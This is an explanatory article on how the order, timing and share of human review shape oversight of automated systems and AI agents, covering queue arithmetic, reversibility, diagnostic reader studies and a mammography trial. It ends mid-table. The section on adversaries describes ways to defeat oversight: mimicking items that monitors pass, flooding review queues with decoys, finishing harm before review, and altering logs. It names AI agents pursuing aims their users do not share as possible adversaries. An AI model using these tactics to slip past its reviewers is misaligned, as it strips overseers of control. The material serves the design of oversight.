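# When people and AI check each other's work: how the order and timing of review shape oversight

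## Where a person can stand in a review process

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Checking every decision by hand is slow and expensive, so organisations usually give part of the work to software. Airports do this with luggage, banks with card payments and hospitals with X-ray images. Companies have begun to do it with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that edit files, answer customers or move money with little supervision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call such oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. That depends partly on the quality of the software, the skill of the person and the person's place in the process. The person may review items before or after the software does, may act before the action takes effect or long after,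 and may see every item or very few.

### Four arrangements and three choices

In pre-screening, an automated check runs on every item first and determines which items a person reviews, or how closely. American airports screen checked luggage this way. According to the *Checked Baggage Capability Maturation Roadmap* (2023) from the TSA, the agency that runs airport screening, a scanner examines every bag that fits inside it, officers look at the images of bags that set off an alarm, and they open the bags they cannot clear on the screen. If a bag fits the scanner and raises no alarm, no officer looks at its contents before it flies. The TSA handled about 1.4 million checked bags a day before the Covid pandemic.

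Retrospective review, also called post-hoc audit, means checking a decision after it has taken effect. For example, an employer might pay expense claims the day they arrive and have an accountant check them at the end of the month. Sampled review means checking only a fraction of decisions, chosen at random or by risk, as ticket inspectors do when they board only some trains. In asynchronous escalation, the system keeps running while flagged items wait in a queue for a person. A bank might let an unusual card payment through and have an analyst open the case an hour later.

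Organisations combine these positions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for digital media, describes how the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests into three groups before handing work to an agent. The agent handles about 60% of the requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. This is an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a human or automated reviewer allows it. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which include security changes.

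The names of the arrangements often combine three choices that an organisation can make separately: who looks first, whether the action waits for the check, and what share of items a person sees. With luggage, the machine looks first, the bag waits, and officers see only some of the bags. The bank in the example above makes the same choices about order and share, but the payment does not wait. Putting the machine first does not necessarily reduce what people see, since a hospital could have software read every X-ray first and still have a radiologist read every one. An organisation can promise "human review" without specifying any of these choices. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, does distinguish a reviewer who checks each output before it goes out from a supervisor who watches the system's overall behaviour.

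The order of review matters even when the person sees everything, because an answer they have already seen can pull their judgement towards it, whether it is right or wrong. This effect is called anchoring. For this reason, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers how to check software that AI models write and test, proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

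### Rates, capacity and delay

A check's catch rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful or wrong items that it stops. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. The two usually rise and fall together, because a stricter setting flags more of both kinds. Every alarm takes up an officer's time, so the TSA tries to improve detection without letting alarms in the field rise above their present level.

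Neither rate tells a reviewer what a flag is worth. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful before any check. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*,

share of flags that are real = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is small, harmless items are so numerous that even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real finds. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, calls this a familiar problem in medicine, where a good test for a rare condition still gives many false alarms. Software that monitors AI agents has the same problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector of failed agent runs that caught 63% of failures at a false alarm rate of 10%. On test data in which 87% of runs had failed, nearly every flag was right.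 If 5% of runs failed, a quarter of the detector's flags would be right, and if 1% failed, 6% would be. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that one detector, with its threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were under attack.

Review capacity is the number of items that the available people can examine properly in a given time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, meaning that the number of items times the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. Beyond that limit, reviewers skip some items or read all of them less carefully, and either way they catch a smaller share of errors. Naito's constraint is an uncalibrated hypothesis, but it has some support from patent offices, where promotions cut examiners' hours per application. Promoted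 examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

In a small exercise reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with expertise in the subject to check an AI grader's marks on 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

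Capacity also governs review latency, the time between an action or post and the reviewer's decision on it. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), which models journals that screen papers with AI before human referees see them, treats the human stage as a queue. If papers arrive at rate *M* and reviewers can process them at rate *μ*, the expected time in review is 1/(*μ* − *M*), which rises steeply as the gap between the two rates closes. To keep the gap open, organisations can set the threshold for a flag by the volume of alerts their staff can handle, as *Structural Baselines* recommends. They can also fix a budget of human reviews and use two thresholds, as in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), so that software decides the clear cases at both ends and people decide the uncertain ones in between.

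### How much harm is still to come

A check prevents harm only if it catches the item, and only the harm that has not happened yet. For any one harmful item, then,

harm avoided = chance that the check catches the item × share of its harm still to come when it does.

At an approval gate, all of the harm is still to come, because nothing has happened yet. Afterwards, the share still to come shrinks over the exposure window, the time during which a harmful item is live before someone stops it. The speed varies from case to case; for social media posts, researchers express it as a half-life. A mediocre check done early can therefore prevent more harm than an excellent one done late. A gate that catches half of all harmful items avoids 50% of the harm, while a later review that catches 90% of them when a quarter of the harm is still to come avoids 22.5%. This calculation leaves out the delay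 that the gate imposes on harmless items.

How much a reviewer can fix after an action depends on its reversibility, meaning whether and how completely someone can restore the earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action can write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a sent message fails the third requirement because its readers still know what it said. Even when someone can compensate for an action, such as by issuing a refund, the action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

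Even when an action can be undone, undoing it gets harder with time. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased legitimate changes made after the agent's edit. Actions that cross from one organisation to another are even harder to undo. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that the organisation that sent the data or made the commitment can no longer reverse the action alone and has to rely on cooperation, contracts or courts.

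Irreversible actions are not rare for AI agents. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into a five-class scale. The lowest class, for tools that only read, held 333 of them. Of the other 203, 115 fell into the class for the least recoverable effects, which includes any intended delivery of content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed a selection with AI assistance, the new ratings were higher far more often than lower.

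If an action does all its harm at once and nobody can reverse it, the second factor in the relation is zero as soon as the action takes effect. The product is then zero whatever the catch rate, so late review can't prevent any of that harm. It may still deter bad behaviour, as ticket inspections do, because people know they could be caught. It also lets an organisation compensate or warn those affected by a wrong payment or a leaked file. And it can lead to changes in the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which stops a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which uses data from days or weeks to guide retraining or redesign so that the same fault does less harm in future.

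The practical advice is fairly uniform. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it deserves before it happens. It also argues for judging an undo by its consequences, since reverting a local file does not retract a release. IMDA recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and having the system refuse them by default if the approver cannot be reached.

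### An invented example

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its one reviewer can examine 200 actions in an eight-hour day. These numbers are invented. Suppose also, generously, that the reviewer recognises every harmful action on sight, and that all harmful actions are equally bad.

The company would need 50 such reviewers for a person to approve every action. With only one, each action would get just under three seconds instead of 2.4 minutes. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when a person must approve many mostly harmless items, would probably eliminate what attention was left.

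If the reviewer still checks every action, but only after it happens, the actions no longer have to wait, but the reviewer has just as much to read. Getting through the first day's actions would take 50 working days, while the unread pile grew by 9,800 a day. Reviewing a random sample of 200 a day makes it explicit that most actions will go unread. The sample contains 0.2 harmful actions a day on average, or one every five days, and no person ever reads the other 9.8 harmful actions from each day.

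An automated check with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% would flag 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The reviewer would then have about 109 flags to check, of which one in twelve is real, and could comfortably get through them in a day.

| Arrangement | Actions read per day | Harmful actions read | Harmful actions no person reads | Harm still to come at the decision |
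|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate for everything, 50 reviewers | 10,000 | 10 | 0 | All |
| Retrospective review of everything, one reviewer | 200 | 0.2 | 9.8 | Little, and less each day |
| Random sample after the event | 200 | 0.2 | 9.8 | Depends on the delay |
| Pre-screening, flagged actions wait | 109 | 9 | 1 | All |
| Asynchronous escalation of the same flags | 109 | 9 | 1 | Depends on the delay |

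Pre-screening and asynchronous escalation send the same 109 actions to the same reviewer. If flagged actions wait for review, the company avoids nine tenths of the harm. If they go ahead before review, the company avoids 45% of the harm when half of it is still to come at the time the reviewer decides, and none when the actions are irreversible. These figures assume a perfect reviewer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI flags for mistakes in US food benefits, assumed that staff who look at a real error correct it 80% of the time. At that rate, the reviewer here would stop about seven harmful actions instead of nine.

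Waits can also grow sharply as the false alarm rate rises. With 109 flags a day and a capacity of 200, the queue formula gives an expected wait of about five minutes. If the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.9%, there are about 199 flags a day and the expected wait is almost seven working hours. If the rate rises slightly further, the queue never clears. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to track the age of the queue and decide in advance whether they will slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers when load exceeds capacity.

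Random sampling and pre-screening leave different kinds of harmful actions unread. Under random sampling, chance determines which ones are missed, so the 0.2 that the reviewer finds resemble the 9.8 that go unread and give some indication of what those are like. Under pre-screening, the one that gets through each day is whatever the software fails to recognise, and it may well be the same sort of action day after day. A reviewer who sees only flagged actions cannot discover what the software misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and that appointing competent reviewers is not enough.

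The company could use the reviewer's 91 spare examinations to check a random sample of the 9,891 unflagged actions. This would turn up a missed harmful action about once in 109 working days, which is little evidence, but the only evidence in this example about what the software misses. The reviewer would probably find them even less often, because errors that software misses can be hard for people to spot too. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) looked at face recognition systems that had wrongly declared two people to be the same. At stricter settings the algorithms made fewer such mistakes, but people found the remaining ones harder to spot, and their detection rate at the strictest setting was less than half the rate at lower settings. The company therefore can't simply multiply the catch rates of two checks as if they were independent.

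### Honest error and adversaries

The numbers above hold only if the ten harmful actions stay the same however review is arranged. That assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes, because an agent that confuses two customers with similar names does so about equally often whatever the company's review policy is. But an adversary who knows the arrangement will adapt to it, and the numbers will then change.

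Someone trying to get past pre-screening would naturally make harmful items look like those that the software lets through. A 90% catch rate measured on last year's cases is a poor guide to cases designed to avoid the check, so the TSA revises its detection requirements as it receives intelligence about new threats. Disguising an action does not help it avoid a random sample, because every action has the same 2% chance of selection. But random sampling cannot stop someone who accepts those odds. A purely calculating offender who faces a 2% chance of discovery will be deterred only by a penalty more than 50 times the gain.

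Under asynchronous escalation, an adversary can try to complete the harm before the reviewer reaches the flag. It can also flood the queue with harmless decoys that look suspicious. In the invented company, about 92 of these a day would push the queue past the reviewer's capacity. Retrospective review depends on the record, which an adversary may try to alter.

Attackers can also target the reviewers. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats human oversight as a new attack surface, open to stolen credentials, bribery and coercion of staff, and tampering with logs. The paper counts AI agents among the possible adversaries because research suggests that language models can pursue aims their users do not share.

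This affects how an organisation should measure its catch rate. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work under review and counting how many the reviewers find, which is almost the only way to measure the rate when real cases are rare. But the result applies only to errors that resemble the planted ones. To learn how well the process holds up against an adversary, the organisation needs testers who know how it works and are trying to get something past it.

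## Diagnosis experiments: judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Doctors who work with an AI can rely on its answers too much or too little. In *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, Kocak and Cuocolo (2026) describe automation bias as a tendency to accept an AI's suggestions even when they are incorrect, and algorithmic aversion as a tendency to ignore them, out of mistrust or after a bad experience. A hospital can try to limit automation bias by having doctors give their own answer before they see the AI's. In the experiment that tested this most directly, doctors who answered first followed less of the AI's bad advice, but also less of its good advice.

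### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran that experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked the same 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. They had help from an AI tool that averaged the estimates of eight neural networks. It gave a confidence score for every finding and showed a red flag when the score reached 60%.

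Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray (the AI-first group). The other eight gave provisional answers, then revealed the AI's output and could revise their answers (the commit-first group). Both groups had a median of nine years' experience. The researchers scored the answers against labels from 10 to 13 other radiologists per image, counting a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it. They favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed, because anchoring is easier to detect on hard cases.

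| Result | AI first (11 readers) | Own answer first (8 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the reader also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, on findings that radiologists usually agree about | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, on the same findings | 62% | 66% |
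| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Second opinions wanted on findings that the reader reported and the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Images on which the reader called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two-point gap in overall agreement looks small partly because most findings were absent from most dogs, and readers and the AI seldom disagreed about absent findings. The effect of a flag is easier to see close to the 60% threshold, where the AI gave findings nearly the same scores but flagged only those above the line. AI-first readers reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, a difference of 28 points. Commit-first readers reported 40% and 25%, a difference of 15 points.

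This influence was mostly on minor findings. When the AI flagged something that did not need urgent care, AI-first readers reported it 76% of the time and commit-first readers 65%. For findings that did need urgent care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison only after seeing their results, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but it fits the radiologists' comments that the AI had mostly helped with minor or incidental findings.

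AI-first readers scored two points higher on accuracy than commit-first readers when the AI was right and four points lower when it was wrong. Both differences are about as large as their standard errors, so their direction is more believable than their size. When the AI was right, AI-first readers missed 11% of the findings that were present, against 8% in the commit-first group, but their accuracy was still higher because they raised fewer false alarms.

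The researchers had expected commit-first readers to be much slower, but the average times were nearly identical, at 189 and 191 seconds. However, individual readers took from about one minute to more than six per image, so a modest difference could easily go undetected in a group of 19.

Requests for a second opinion matter for safety. The radiologists marked any finding on which they would have consulted a colleague in their daily work. When AI-first readers reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's view 22% of the time, against 9% for commit-first readers. The margins of error are again wide. But if the pattern is real, readers who see the AI's answer first are more likely to seek a further human check when they disagree with it than readers who have already committed to their own answer.

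### Why the first answer sticks

After seeing the AI's output, commit-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Sixty-five of those changes moved towards the AI, about 5% of the cases where readers had disagreed with it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite psychological research on why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including the tendency to favour evidence that confirms it.

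None of these causes depends on whether the advice is correct. A reader who disagrees with the AI does not know which of them is wrong, so anything that makes the reader hold more firmly to their first answer will make them more likely to reject good advice as well as bad. To do better in both cases, the reader would need a way to tell good advice from bad, and recording an answer early does not provide one.

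A little arithmetic shows when the trade is worth making. On a yes-or-no question, if the reader and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Suppose that committing first lowers the reader's chance of switching to the AI's answer by *d*, whoever is right. Then

change in the share of disagreements settled correctly = *d* × (1 − *q*) − *d* × *q* = *d* × (1 − 2*q*).

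This is positive only when *q* is below one half, so committing first improves accuracy if the AI is usually wrong when it disagrees with the reader, and lowers it otherwise. The AI's overall accuracy matters only relative to the reader's.

We can roughly estimate *q* for the dog X-rays from the published figures. Commit-first readers' final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was four percentage points more accurate than they were. The AI must therefore have been right in about two thirds of the disagreements (7.5 of the 11 points). With this tool and these readers, keeping the first answer caused more errors than it prevented. A weaker tool, or one used on a kind of patient missing from its training data, could reverse the result.

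This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which a hospital would not do. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a reader who marked all of them absent would have been 93% accurate, more accurate than either group, while missing every finding that was present. A hospital choosing between the two orders should calculate *q* separately for missed findings and false alarms, and give more weight to the error that harms its patients more.

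### Physicians and a language model

Physicians working with a language model changed their answers much more readily. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked on both this study and the dog X-ray study. The AI was a version of GPT-4, a model now several generations old, with special instructions. Twenty-seven physicians saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference works, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It replied with its own analysis and a table of agreements and disagreements, and the physicians then chose whether to revise their answers.

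Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the AI-first physicians an average of 85% and the commit-first physicians 82%, an AI-first advantage of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could not rule out a useful advantage for AI first or a small one for commit first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

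Both groups did better than physicians without AI, who averaged 75%. The 75% came from the commit-first group's initial answers, so some of that group's 6.8-point gain may reflect a second look at the case rather than the AI's advice. After seeing the AI's analysis, the group's scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's average with AI.

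These physicians revised their answers much more than the veterinary radiologists did, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why. One plausible reason is that the language model gave arguments for and against each diagnosis, while the X-ray tool gave only a flag and a score. The physicians also had to choose explicitly whether to revise or keep each answer, and they had a few open questions to reconsider instead of 33 boxes. If this explanation is right, a hospital can make clinicians less stubborn about answers they committed to first by changing how the AI presents a disagreement.

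Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of commit-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. The system had received the physician's answers along with the case, and instructions to disregard them did not fully work. A second opinion from a model that has read the first is not independent, so its agreement with the physician is less reassuring than it appears. Hospitals could avoid the problem by having the model analyse the case and save its answer before anyone enters the physician's.

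The effect on time was again unclear. AI-first physicians took 631 seconds per case and commit-first physicians took 688, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six commit-first physicians who had not followed the procedure, the commit-first time rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant.

### Late advice as a challenge to an expert

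Whether a doctor revises may also depend on how hard the case is. *The Devil's Advocate* reports a crossover experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Each doctor worked both with the AI's answer shown beside the video and with it shown only after their own decision. Late advice led to useful reflection and better results on cases of medium difficulty, but could make results worse on difficult ones. Early advice met less resistance but risked automation bias on simple cases.

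*The Devil's Advocate* attributes this pattern to professional identity. When advice arrives after a decision, the doctor can compare the two directly, and a contradiction can feel like a threat to a senior doctor's standing. This is plausible, and the crossover design helps by comparing each doctor with themselves. But difficult and easy cases also differ in how much they tire the doctor and how good the AI's advice is, and either difference could produce a similar pattern. With thirty people divided over several levels of difficulty, there is not much data for separating these causes.

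*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of an article in the medical journal JAMA, reports that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found aversion to algorithms, and that this aversion was strongest among people with high expertise. It also raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. This is awkward for hospitals because the people best qualified to overrule the AI may also be the least willing to take its advice.

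### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a doctor with no pride at stake has to judge how much the AI's answer adds to what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied this judgment with 227 professional radiologists, using chest X-ray cases from 324 past patients. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. A panel of five specialists supplied the reference answers.

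The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their average performance, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

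The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was itself unsure, or when the radiologist had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form,

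log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × strength of the AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds from the reader's own reading.

A perfect reasoner would set *b* and *d* to one and count the AI's evidence only for what it adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement (*b* was smaller than *d*). They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both judgements came largely from the same X-ray.

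A radiologist can make both of these mistakes and still end up too close to the AI's answer, even though the two seem to have opposite effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Taken alone, the AI's result would multiply those odds by 4. But most of what the AI picked up is a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, so the result should multiply them only by 1.5, for a chance of 27%. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap but gives the AI half weight multiplies the odds by 2 and arrives at 33%, which is still too high despite the discount.

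For the same reason, committing to an answer first is not enough to prevent these mistakes. In one part of the experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' cases without the AI and then read the same cases with it. The estimates of how radiologists update come partly from these readings, so the mistakes appeared in data from people who had already recorded an independent judgement. Answering first keeps a radiologist's initial assessment independent of the AI's, but it does not teach them how to combine the two.

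Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. This would save radiologists' time, but the AI would read some images with no human review, which is a much larger change in oversight than switching whether the radiologist or the AI answers first.

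### Jurors and the second look

Legal risk, as well as accuracy, is a reason to have a radiologist read a scan before seeing the AI's result. Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, asked 282 people to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit. In the case, an AI correctly flagged an emergency patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist missed the bleeding. Doctors then gave a drug that made the bleeding worse, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

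Of the participants who read about a single interpretation, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those who read about two. The radiologist made the same mistake with the same consequences in both versions, so the procedure alone accounts for the difference of 22 percentage points. But the experiment changed both the number of interpretations and their order, so it cannot show whether participants gave credit for the independent first judgement or merely for looking twice.

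Jurors also respond to what they know about the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same team in which both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient, but the share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

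Such judgements can affect care before anyone goes to court. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that radiologists have reason not to disagree with an AI, because they will be judged more harshly if they turn out to be wrong. When they accept a false alarm, patients bear the anxiety and expense of extra tests. Recording a first reading before seeing the AI's answer lowers this penalty for disagreeing and might give radiologists more freedom to overrule false alarms.

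Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that two readings will take longer, and leaves it to each practice to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers also expect the first reading to reduce anchoring and so, presumably, to improve diagnosis. The veterinary study supports only the first of these expectations, since readers who committed first anchored less but were no more accurate. The two readings that protect the radiologist in court might therefore not help the patient, especially if the first becomes a formality.

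The result may also not hold in other countries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that the evidence of jurors punishing doctors for rejecting AI advice comes from the United States. In some other legal systems, court-appointed experts decide whether the doctor is liable.

### Two people and one biometric match

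The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to overreliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to some of the most consequential uses, in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

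The rule is not yet in force. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 changes, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date when the part of the Act containing Article 14 starts to apply to systems of this kind.

The second reviewer adds more when the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both will confirm only 4% when their errors are independent, but close to 20% when the same lookalikes fool them both.

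Article 14(5) requires separate verification, which should stop one reviewer from copying the other. It does not require either reviewer to judge the faces before seeing the software's result. That would hardly be possible in this kind of search, because reviewers have nothing to review until the software proposes a match. An organisation could still reduce anchoring by hiding the software's confidence score and mixing in pairs of faces that it knows do not match.

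### From test images to daily practice

Small reader studies are good at isolating a cause because different people judge the same images under different arrangements, and the researchers have a reference answer for each image. The researchers can also make up the AI's results. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), a pilot study of lung cancer detection, they used no real AI and chose the results themselves, so they controlled how many were wrong and on which images. A working hospital could not deliberately introduce errors into its patients' care, and might wait years for enough real ones to compare.

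The same experimental control makes it hard to tell how large an effect would be in a clinic. Fogliato and colleagues chose difficult images, where advice can make the most difference. In ordinary work, the reader and the AI agree immediately on more cases, and the order makes no difference to those. The radiologists in that study had one image per dog and no clinical history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. Everett and colleagues used written summaries, so their physicians never had to decide what to ask a patient or which test to order first.

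Low effort in the laboratory is probably a smaller worry, because the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were about as accurate as those who originally read the same patients' X-rays at Stanford's hospital.

Habits are harder to study in one or two sessions. In the veterinary study, the groups differed by under 10 points in how often they called the AI useful for the first five images, and by as much as 30 points for the last five. Opinions were still changing after 40 images, so we can't tell where they would have settled after a year. Compliance may also decline. Six of the 43 commit-first physicians departed from the procedure on at least one case, even with a member of the research team available to help. A radiologist with a full worklist has more reason to enter a token first answer and wait for the AI's.

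Finding out whether patients do better takes much larger studies in working clinics, such as the Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Kocak and Cuocolo describe another, covering tens of thousands of routine mammograms, in which the AI's reading came last. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. If they agreed that it was clear but the AI flagged it, an arbitrator reviewed the case, so neither radiologist had to be persuaded to change their first answer. This process found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, with few additional recalls.

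## Breast cancer screening: the AI sorts images before radiologists read them

In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the AI scored each mammogram before any radiologist saw it. The score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the image.

Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Nearly all of that work goes on healthy women, since Swedish screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, and breast radiologists are scarce in many countries. But the second reader does find additional cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023), which used 24 months of follow-up on Danish women, reported that the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers and double reading detected 73.9%. On those figures, dropping the second reader for everyone would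 miss about one in seven of the cancers that double reading finds. The MASAI trial tested whether a programme could safely use one reader for most women and two for the rest.

### How MASAI allocated its readers

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and 172 opted out of the trial. After a radiographer took the images, software randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the 16 radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

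In the AI group, the procedure was as follows:

1. A commercial program, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Its developers had calibrated it to put roughly a tenth of examinations at each score; in the trial, 7.2% scored 10.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The second could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region.
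3. The radiologist saw the score from the start. At scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the end of the first reading, which limits anchoring.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests or referred her images to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

A person read every image. The software could remove the second reader, but it could not clear or recall anyone. The 368 examinations it failed to score went back to ordinary double reading.

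Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, deliberately biased radiologists by showing them the AI's score. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms at low scores, knowing that cancer is rare there, and to miss fewer cancers at high scores, knowing that it is common there. The radiologists still used their own judgment. Although their instructions were to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, they recalled only 38.9% of them.

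The arrangement saves work because most cancers are in the examinations that the AI scores highest. Lång and colleagues reported results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Of the 244 cancers found, 208 were in examinations with a score of 10, or one for every 14 examinations. Another 30 were in examinations with scores of 8 or 9, or one in 212. Three quarters of the women had scores of 1 to 7, and six cancers were found among them, or about one in 5,000.

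If a second reader adds 16% to the number of cancers found at every score, as the Danish figures imply, second readings would have found about one more cancer in 30,464 readings at scores of 1 to 7, and about 29 more in 2,875 readings at a score of 10. The real gain at low scores could be larger, because a cancer that the software scores too low may also be hard for a single reader to see.

### More cancers found, and no proven fall in those missed

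Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than those without (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 compared with 765). They also made 44% fewer readings. Nobody timed the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the first 80,000 women's results that AI support saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming a rate of 50 examinations an hour.

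MASAI's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. The trial used this measure because a higher count of detected cancers does not prove that screening has improved. Some of the extra cancers may grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and the count leaves out cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

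| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
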